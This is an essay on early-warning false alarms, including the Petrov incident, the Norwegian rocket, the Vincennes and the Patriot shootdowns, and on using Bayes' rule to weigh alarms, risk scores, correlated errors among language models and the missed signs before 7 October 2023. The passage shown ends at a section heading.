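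The design failed with high clouds because they lie above most of the absorbing air. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that these clouds, which usually scatter sunlight in every direction, reflected it into the sensor in a concentrated beam. As different clouds caught the light, the system counted one launch after another.

So the five reports had a single cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate checks wrong at once. An officer who took the second reported launch as confirmation of the first would have counted one trick of the light as two pieces of evidence.

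Petrov later gave three reasons for disbelieving the warning, according to Physics Today. The main one was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only that year. The ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

The radar evidence was weak at first because Soviet radars could detect a warhead only when it rose above the horizon. For the first quarter of an hour, their screens would have been just as empty in a real attack. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that the satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders those extra minutes. During that time, the radars could not check the satellites' warnings.

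Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was stronger, but it depended on a guess about American plans. A country that wanted to kill the Soviet leadership or blind Soviet radars might begin with only a few missiles. The argument also worked because the fault happened to produce few false detections. If the clouds had produced 200 flashes, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to believe the attack was real.

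### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Petrov had no power to launch anything. His centre checked the satellites' warnings, and those it judged valid went to the main early-warning command centre. Above that were the General Staff and the few political leaders who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled its officers telephoning him for more information. If so, he could not have kept the alarm from them and could only tell them what he thought of it.

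Even that part of the story is a little unclear. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", but in the usual version, which Korducki follows, he called it a false alarm. The usual version seems more likely, because it is hard to see how he could have told the General Staff nothing when they were asking.

The claim that he alone prevented a war also requires that his superiors would have accepted the warning if he had validated it. The leaders would then have had to order a launch before their radars could confirm the attack, or ignore the radars when they detected nothing. Nobody has shown that they would have done so, and Forden and colleagues say it is unclear how a launch would have been authorised at the time.

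But the opposite claim, that Petrov's decision made no difference, is no better supported. Andropov seems to have feared a surprise attack more than his colleagues did. A validated warning would have left him and a few others with minutes to decide whether to launch, in one of the worst months of the Cold War. Petrov removed that risk, though nobody can say how large it was.

Petrov's superiors praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook, according to press accounts collected by the National Security Archive. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the hardware had gone into service too early. Any colleague who heard about this would have learned that an officer could be punished even when he was right.

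The engineers drew a better lesson, which was that a second check has to be independent of the particular fault. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began to use another satellite, high over the Atlantic, as a backup. It made the same kind of observation as the first, so it would not have satisfied the American rule of dual phenomenology. But the change of position was enough for this fault, because the backup viewed the missile fields from a very different angle and sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once.

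### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large four-stage rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says the flight path included a corridor from the missile silos of North Dakota to Moscow. To Russian radar operators, the rocket looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The scientists had notified neighbouring countries in advance, but according to the engineering blog CR4, the notice never reached the radar crew at Olenegorsk.

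The radar had correctly detected a rocket. A single missile could also make military sense, since one nuclear explosion at high altitude might blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The warning reached Russian president Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and their nuclear briefcases were activated, which would let them confer and authorise a launch.

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) quotes his argument that no leader had before opened such a briefcase with a real threat in view and an immediate launch possible. Nikolai Devyanin, the briefcase's chief designer, said that by the time Yeltsin heard of the rocket the command system was "operating in combat mode".

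Others who knew the Russian system well disagree. General Vladimir Dvorkin said that nobody had taken even the first steps towards retaliation. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, for the view that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake and stood down. Pavel Podvig, who helped explain the Petrov alarm, also doubts that the incident was so dangerous. Some observers add that Russian satellites may have shown that no missiles were leaving the United States.

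These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Devyanin was describing the state of a communications network and Dvorkin was describing what the nuclear forces did. A briefcase that opens so that a president can consult his commanders is working as intended. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 never reached the stage at which the president would have joined the call, so in that sense Pry is right that 1995 went further. But the sceptics have the better case on how near anyone came to a launch, because the rocket was alone and heading north, away from Russia, and the two countries were on fairly good terms.

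### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, whose tapes recorded what the operators' consoles showed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, and comments from his superiors.

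The tapes show an aircraft in its assigned airway, climbing steadily and sending an ordinary civilian code. The aircraft was above 12,000 feet and flying at about 380 knots when the captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key. He believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards him and gaining speed.

The error began with the ship's identification equipment, which sends out a radio query and displays the coded reply from an aircraft's transponder. All aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, and for almost 90 seconds the operator left it receiving replies from the area around the airport, which the Iranian air force also used. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied with a Mode II code that American intelligence associated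 with F-14s. The operator announced an F-14. The code appeared only briefly, but somebody had already typed "F-14" next to the airliner's symbol on the large display.

The crew had a chance to correct the mistake. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) blames this on the dark room, confusion over time zones, and the flight running 27 minutes late.

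Everything else Rogers knew seemed to fit an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and in April its fighters had flown from there during a sea battle with the Americans. The aircraft was heading for his ship and did not answer radio warnings. But an airliner might not have answered either. By Cox's count, the Vincennes sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency, three on the civilian one, and none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using.

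Rogers treated the alarm with caution at this stage. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because his sensors had picked up no fighter radar. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other sent loose equipment flying. By ten miles, an F-14 with a modified missile could already have been in range, and his own defences would work less well the closer it came.

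### Why the crew reported a descent

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer tracking the air picture began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer Rogers trusted most on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He testified that he did so because he had no reason to doubt his men. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. Three others also remembered a descent, but it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently.

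Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists to explain the mismatch, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, his mind may have altered the incoming data to fit. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that someone had confused the airliner's distance with its altitude. As the airliner approached, its distance fell while its altitude rose, so anyone who mixed up the two numbers would have reported a descent. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles had hit it.

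Cox favours another explanation, which the Naval Postgraduate School paper *The Vicennes incident* also examines. The ship first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The computers then merged its track with one from the frigate USS Sides and changed the number to 4131. The old number went to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, but the answer he got accurately described the jet, which was descending towards its carrier.

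Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up between tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have asked for the old number. The tapes show that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. The ship's report after the shooting gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but they do not explain why the petty officer kept reporting a descent with the right data in front of him.

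Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought this last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers had to treat it as a threat until somebody proved otherwise, but "the proof never came". Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

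Crowe's defence is probably an accurate account of the rules, but it shifts the fault to the rules themselves. Local instructions required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist ordered a correction. An airliner from Bandar Abbas was therefore under suspicion from the start, and its pilots had only a few minutes to show that it was not a threat, without knowing that anyone suspected it.

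The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, understood the situation better. Some of its sailors identified the aircraft as an Iranian airliner, and its captain, David Carlson, decided that it was no threat. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis ship had the better picture. The US Department of Defense report is less clear. It lists the F-14's limited ability to attack ships among Carlson's reasons for seeing no threat, so he may not have ruled out a fighter. Either way, his trust in the most advanced equipment in the Gulf discouraged him from offering a useful second opinion.

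Rogers had also created some of the time pressure. Cox reports that Rogers had taken the ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after a gunboat fired about ten rounds ahead of the ship's helicopter. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, and Rogers later received a medal for his period in command, while Petrov was reprimanded even though he had been right.

### The Patriot shootdowns

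The Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computers classify whatever its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Letting a computer fire without approval was reasonable there, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

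The Patriot system's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the nine did any damage. But in the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack, which did not happen.

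Late on 22 March, British time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore believed they were the target and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

Each institution explained this differently, and all of the explanations may be true. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said that the crew had followed the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British defence ministry also pointed to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that nobody had fixed the problem after training exercises revealed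 it. A battery also had weak links to other units and could be "very much alone".

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a human decision before anything fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

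An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. The remaining training was mostly rote drills, and it taught crews to trust the software. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at tracking everything else in the sky had deteriorated.

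In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about automation bias, the psychologists' term for accepting a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley does not want operators to overrule the computer constantly, because a crew that trusted it too little would be too slow in a mass missile attack. He objects that the Army treated supervising an automatic system as an easy job, when it is a very hard one that involves long hours of boredom before a minute of panic.

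### What separates the two groups

| Case | What the machine showed | What else people knew or could have checked | Time available | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | A massive missile attack, by most accounts | Khrushchev was in New York, and the radar was new | Up to 20 minutes | Officers at NORAD |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches | The satellites were new, and radars could check them later | About 30 minutes to impact | Petrov judged the warning, but only political leaders could order a launch |
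| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | One real rocket of unknown purpose | Relations were fairly good, and radar could follow its path | Perhaps 10 minutes | Yeltsin and his military chiefs |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The altitude was on nearby consoles, and another ship saw no threat | Under 4 minutes | The captain, with his commander's agreement |
| Patriot, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile, then a ballistic missile | The sky was full of friendly aircraft | Often too little to consult higher command | The crew in the first case, the automatic mode in effect in the second |

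The cases differ most clearly in what people risked by waiting. A nuclear power that waited ten minutes for its radars to check an alarm might lose some of its forces, but it would still have weapons to answer with, and a mistaken launch would be irreversible. It therefore needed proof that the alarm was real before it launched. Rogers and the Patriot crews thought they would die if they waited and the threat was real, so they treated an aircraft as hostile unless they had proof that it wasn't.

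Time mattered too, though less directly than the table suggests. The adviser on the Vincennes had the couple of seconds it takes to read an altitude off a console. But he and Rogers lacked spare attention, with a gun battle going on and a man shouting over the circuit. In the nuclear cases, the officers had little to do except think about the alarm.

People reasoned in much the same way in both groups of cases, but their expectations helped in one and did harm in the other. Petrov compared the five reported missiles with the attack he expected, and they didn't match. The crew of the Vincennes made the same kind of comparison with an unidentified aircraft, and it matched well enough. Petrov's expectations of an American attack were not obviously better founded than the crew's expectations of an Iranian one, which rested on recent events. He was lucky that the false signal was so unlike the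 attack he expected.

Independent information existed in nearly every case, and whether people rightly doubted a warning or misread it depended on whether that information reached the person deciding. Nobody had to request the news that Khrushchev was in New York. On the Vincennes, several screens showed the correct altitude, but the captain relied on spoken reports from people who had all heard the same announcement of an F-14. Their agreement added almost no evidence, just as the second launch warning Petrov received added none to the first.

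The effect of training is harder to judge, because the sources describe training in detail only for the crews that failed. What people had learned about the machine's mistakes does seem to matter. Petrov knew that his satellites were new and unproven, while the Patriot crews had learned that their software was reliable, which was true against the missiles they had practised on.

Nobody who assessed the warnings at Thule or in Petrov's bunker could fire a nuclear weapon. They had time to report their doubts to their superiors, and a launch would have required further mistakes by other people. On the Vincennes and at the Patriot batteries, a single misjudgement was enough, or nearly enough, to shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

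### Why famous rescues mislead

Stories like Petrov's are weak evidence that a sensible person will catch the machine's error, even if every detail is true.

Three successes are too few to show that a human check is reliable. If the probability of failure is the same each time, a check that fails 63% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). A check that fails 26% of the time has about the same chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

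The sample is also biased, because a failure that led to nuclear war would have left few historians to record it. Anyone able to study nuclear false alarms would therefore find that none had led to nuclear war, whether the checks were excellent or merely lucky. The bias is only partial, since a check can fail without causing a war if a later one works. But the absence of a catastrophe is still weaker evidence that the checks were reliable than it seems.

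The cases people remember may not be representative. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, chose three for its study of human judgement in nuclear decisions: the Petrov incident, the Able Archer exercise and the Norwegian rocket. All three make good stories and ended well. The alarm of October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered falling debris as a missile, has no hero and is far less well known, although the National Security Archive has published the records. Governments kept many such records secret for decades, and they had most reason to hide the embarrassing ones.

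More importantly, the rescues show that people can reject false alarms, but not that they can recognise real attacks. None of the attacks was real, so an officer who dismissed every warning unread would also have been right each time. Nobody knows whether Petrov would have recognised a genuine attack that began with five missiles. The opposite error, failing to respond to a real attack, occurred in the Gulf in May 1987, when the frigate USS Stark held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached and two missiles killed 37 of its crew. Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision.

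The shootdowns have the opposite bias. Investigators study them because people died, and nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly lets an airliner pass. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, and Patriot crews left almost all of those 41,000 missions alone. The Vincennes case therefore doesn't show that human checks usually fail, any more than the Petrov case shows that they usually work. Still, the errors recur. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines Iran Air 655 and the Patriot cases alongside two later airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020.

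Exercises can measure both kinds of error, which these histories cannot, because the organisers know which targets are real. Fogarty recommended live missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones would fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. Hawley reports that in tests of new Patriot software years after 2003, crews still made the same sort of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

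## How much should an alarm or a risk score change a leader's mind?

A leader who hears that the country may be under attack already has some idea of how likely an attack is. The alarm should change that estimate by an amount that depends on how much more often the system raises an alarm during an attack than on a day without one. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the exact amount. An alarm from a very good system can still be almost certainly false if an attack was very unlikely to begin with, while the same alarm can be close to convincing in a crisis, when an attack was already more likely.

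### One alarm on an ordinary day

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A chance of 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4, because there are four cases without the event for every case with it. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

*odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio*

The prior is the leader's estimate of the odds of an attack before the alarm. A sensible prior starts with the base rate, which is how often such attacks occur. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the chance of getting this alarm if there is an attack by the chance of getting it if there isn't. A ratio of 1 means the alarm is equally likely either way, so it should not change the leader's estimate.

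From January 1979 to June 1980, a period of 547 days, duty officers in the American missile warning system held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, by Hart and Goldwater's count. None of the threats was an attack, so there were about 0.27 false alarms a day. The other numbers in this example are assumptions for illustration. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day was 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years, and the sensors would never miss one.

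The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99,999 by 3.7 gives about 1 chance in 27,000 that the alarm is real. In 270 years, this system would raise one true alarm and about 27,000 false ones. Attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false, even though the system would detect every attack.

Dual phenomenology, the American rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm a launch, makes an alarm much stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose that the second sensor always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the chance of an attack to about 3.6%. That should alarm any leader, since the chance was 1 in 100,000 a few minutes earlier, and it justifies waking people up and watching the next sensor closely. But the odds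 are still about 27 to 1 against an attack, which is far too weak a basis for an irreversible step.

Suppose the same two alarms come during a crisis, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a day, or about 3% a month. The probability that an attack is real is then about 79%, although the sensors are no better. This assumes that false alarms don't become more common in a crisis. They were more common in early 1980, at 0.38 a day, than in 1979, and that higher rate alone would reduce the 79% to 73%.

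### A fault that both sensors share

The second sensor is this valuable only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes both sensors wrong, removes most of that value. Suppose a shared fault causes 10% of the false alarms, and the second sensor wrongly confirms all of these but still only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It then wrongly confirms 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.001), or about 10%, of all false alarms. Its likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to just under 10, and the chance of an attack in the crisis falls from 79% to about 3.6%.

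| Assumed chance of attack that day | Evidence | Chance of attack after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms, independent sensors | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms, shared fault in 10% of false alarms | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two alarms, independent sensors | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two alarms, shared fault in 10% of false alarms | 3.6% |
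| 1 in 10 | Two alarms, shared fault in 10% of false alarms | 80% |

More sensors of the same kind would hardly help. If the fault affects all of them, a hundred confirmations can't raise the odds more than tenfold, because all hundred will agree in that 10% of false alarms. A check that fails for different reasons would help more, even if it were much cruder. If it wrongly confirms 1 in 20 false alarms of every kind, its confirmation raises the 3.6% probability in the crisis to about 42%.

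The 10% is also the hardest figure to find out. Engineers can measure a sensor's own error rate in tests, but they often discover a shared fault only when it causes an alarm.

### Where a leader's fear comes in

A leader's fear affects the result through the starting probability. A leader who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attack today will reach 80% after two alarms from the sensors with a shared fault. For a calm colleague who starts at 1 in 100,000, the same alarms raise the probability to 1 in 2,700. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and the rule can't settle which of them is right, but it does show that they disagree about the adversary rather than the alarms.

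The KGB's RYaN programme invited two mistakes. The first was to treat routine events as signs of an attack. The London station reported a blood donor campaign, but Britain holds these in peacetime too, so the report's likelihood ratio was close to 1, and a hundred similar reports would also have been worth almost nothing. The second was to count the same fear twice, by ordering a search out of fear and then treating the resulting reports as new evidence. A leader who does this will become more afraid without having learned anything.

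A risk score needs the same scrutiny as an alarm. To apply Bayes' rule to a VRYAN score below the KGB's critical threshold of 40, an analyst would need to know how often scores that low had occurred before attacks and how often in peaceful years.

### Several models are not several witnesses

A headquarters could ask three language models from different companies whether an adversary is about to attack, or have twenty AI agents read the same intelligence feed. If they all agree, their agreement may provide very little confirmation, even though it may seem strong to the staff.

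One reason is that the agents share their inputs. In June 1980 a single faulty chip caused false missile warnings to appear on screens at two American headquarters. Twenty agents reading the data line that fed those screens would all have correctly reported what it carried, but their agreement would have been no evidence that the missiles existed. The same problem arises when one agent summarises the reports and the others read only its summary.

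The other reason is that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. One data set had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another data set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

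Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A headquarters that chose the best models available would therefore tend to get models that make similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

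Later tests have found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. Part of the shortfall may have come simply from weaker models outvoting the best one.

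Models that agree can be wrong even when they are highly confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The sample is small, and some of the overlap may be due to chance or badly written questions.

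Judging an adversary's intentions is very different from answering exam questions, so none of these percentages belongs directly in a warning calculation. The question "Is an attack coming?" also has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong must agree. The useful figure is how often the second model repeats the first one's false alarm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this by measuring the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer as a share of all cases in which at least one is wrong.

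Suppose two models each raise 10 false alarms in 100 quiet weeks, and 5 of these fall in the same weeks. On that measure, they share 5 of the 15 weeks with a false alarm, or a third. The second model also raises an alarm in half of the weeks when the first raises a false one, so its agreement can at most double the odds of an attack. If their errors were independent, only about one in ten of the first model's false alarms would coincide with one from the second, and agreement could multiply the odds by up to ten.

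### Why nobody can calibrate a score for nuclear attack

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts and a reasonable number of events. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so nobody can check whether a "10% chance" of one means 10%, 1% or nothing.

The peaceful record does set a loose upper limit on the risk of attack. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, 77 years ago, which gives a limit of about 4% a year, or roughly 1 in 9,000 a day. This treats the risk as constant, which it surely wasn't. Even with that assumption, the record is consistent with both a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million. After two independent alarms in the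 example above, the chance of attack would be 27% at the higher daily risk and less than 0.4% at the lower one.

Operators can measure some of the inputs to the calculation. They can count a radar's false alarms and check whether it detects the real missiles that other countries launch in tests. A system that estimates intentions can't be tested this way for nuclear attack, because there are no genuine preparations to try it on.

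### What conflict forecasters can check

Civil wars, coups and armed clashes are far more common, and forecasters have scored their predictions of them for decades. Their results are a useful guide to what a risk score can achieve when people can test it.

In the 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed a computerised crisis warning system. It held records of political acts between countries since 1966, such as promises, protests, threats and seizures. Davies and Bell (1978), in *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System*, explain that its monthly crisis probabilities came from tests of how a conflict indicator had moved in past crises. They demonstrate the system on relations between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1968. The probability of a crisis was 65% in May, 23% in June, 80% in July and 65% in August, when Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia.

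An analyst with those figures would have had good reason to worry in July. But the figure was low in June, when Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, ostensibly for an exercise. The demonstration was also done ten years after the 1968 crisis, and the designers may have used that crisis to set the probabilities, which would make it a weak test. A related DARPA project gathered data on 77 states but studied only four historical crises closely, including Pearl Harbor and the Cuban missile crisis. Hopple (1978), in *Final Report of the Cross-National Crisis Indicators Project*, called the field "theoretically primitive".

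Later systems drew on more cases. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, studied outbreaks of instability around the world from 1955 to 2003. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, reports that the task force's model could distinguish countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy.

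That result is a real achievement, but it's easy to misread. The researchers compared each country heading for trouble with a few stable ones, which is a standard way to study rare events. In the real world, stable countries vastly outnumber those heading for trouble. The table shows how a model performs if it is right about 80% of unstable countries and 80% of stable ones. The last row assumes that instability begins in 2% of cases.

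| Sample | Unstable cases | Stable cases | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Three stable for each unstable | 100 | 300 | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Instability in 2% of cases | 100 | 4,900 | 80 | 980 | 7.5% |

The model is 80% accurate in every row, but a policymaker who acts on its warnings needs the figure in the last column. That figure falls because there are so many more stable countries for the model to wrongly flag.

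Real forecasts show the same effect. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used a famous statistical model of civil war to predict outbreaks from 2000 to 2009. With a warning threshold of 10%, the model caught 15 of 33 outbreaks and raised 256 false alarms. Its accuracy was 79%, but only about 5% of its warnings were correct. Predicting "no civil war" for every country in every year would have been about 97% accurate but would have caught no outbreaks. Raising the threshold to 50% removed all the false alarms, but the model then missed 31 of the 33 outbreaks.

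The political scientists who built that model wanted to explain civil wars, not forecast them, so the test is a little harsh on them. But models built for forecasting have had similar problems. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy tried to predict crises in 25 countries, where crises occurred in about 6% of the half-month periods they examined. Their model was usually more than 90% accurate, but always predicting calm would have been about 94% accurate. They judged that the model missed too many crises and raised too many false alarms.

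Ward and colleagues did their work as part of a larger DARPA project, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began in 2007 and combined several kinds of model. Lockheed Martin, its contractor, presents it in *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* as a "validated" tool to help American commanders decide where to send resources. In 2011 the magazine Wired criticised it for missing the Arab Spring. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) replies that the project covered only Asia at the time. The defence is fair, but a commander who got no warning from the system could easily have taken that as good news about countries it didn't cover.

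The leading open system is ViEWS, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict by country and by small squares on a map. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a rival model that performs almost as well as the best version of ViEWS using only the history of past violence. Given one place that later has conflict and one that doesn't, the model assigns the first a higher risk about 93% of the time. Its average precision (roughly the share of warnings that prove correct, averaged over strict and loose thresholds) is only 0.27. That is much better than guessing, but most of its warnings would be false.

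*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares had that many. Its forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. The example comes from researchers promoting a competing method, which predicted 8 squares, so it may not be typical. But it suggests that these systems are better at predicting that a conflict will continue than at spotting a new one, which a warning of surprise attack requires.

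Still, these forecasters can find out fairly quickly how wrong they are. From August 2024 to July 2025, 77 countries had at least one death from conflict, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). A year of forecasts therefore provides plenty of outcomes to check. Researchers should test language models in the same way, but a model's good calibration on civil wars would not prove that its estimate of the risk of a nuclear attack was reliable.

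### Missed attacks and 7 October 2023

So far, the calculations have supported doubt. But habitual doubt can lead to disaster, as it did in Israel on 7 October 2023, when thousands of attackers led by Hamas crossed from Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage.

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes five signs identified by the Israeli military's inquiry, including the activation of dozens of mobile phone SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces. Intelligence officials had a plausible explanation for each one, usually that the same thing had happened before without an attack. They also thought Hamas might be nervous because of leaks that Israel was considering killing its leaders. Together, the signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert. Commanders did not change the readiness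 of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom died in the fighting.

A separate inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, counted 45 SIM cards that had been switched on. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that agents dismissed them because a similar number had been switched on at the same time a year earlier. Their reasoning was sound for that sign alone, because a sign that also appears in quiet years has a low likelihood ratio.

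The mistake was to treat every sign this way. Suppose each of the five was twice as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night, and the chance of an attack started at 1 in 1,000. One sign raises that chance to only 1 in 500, but five independent signs multiply the odds by 32 and raise it to about 3%. An analyst who explains away each sign and returns to 1 in 1,000 before considering the next will never go above 1 in 500.

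The signs may not have been independent. Fear of assassination, the officials' explanation, could have led Hamas to switch on its phones and move its rockets on the same night, but so could preparations for an attack. The inquiry found that nobody had carried out a structured assessment to compare the two explanations. Few people had all the evidence, and the investigators thought that a single authority with all of it would probably have issued an alert.

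The earlier quiet nights were also less reassuring than they seemed. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Hamas had come close to carrying out its invasion plan at least twice, around holidays in 2022 and 2023. If Hamas prepared an attack and then called it off, the Israelis would have taken the signs for false alarms and trusted them less the next time.

### A starting probability that was too low

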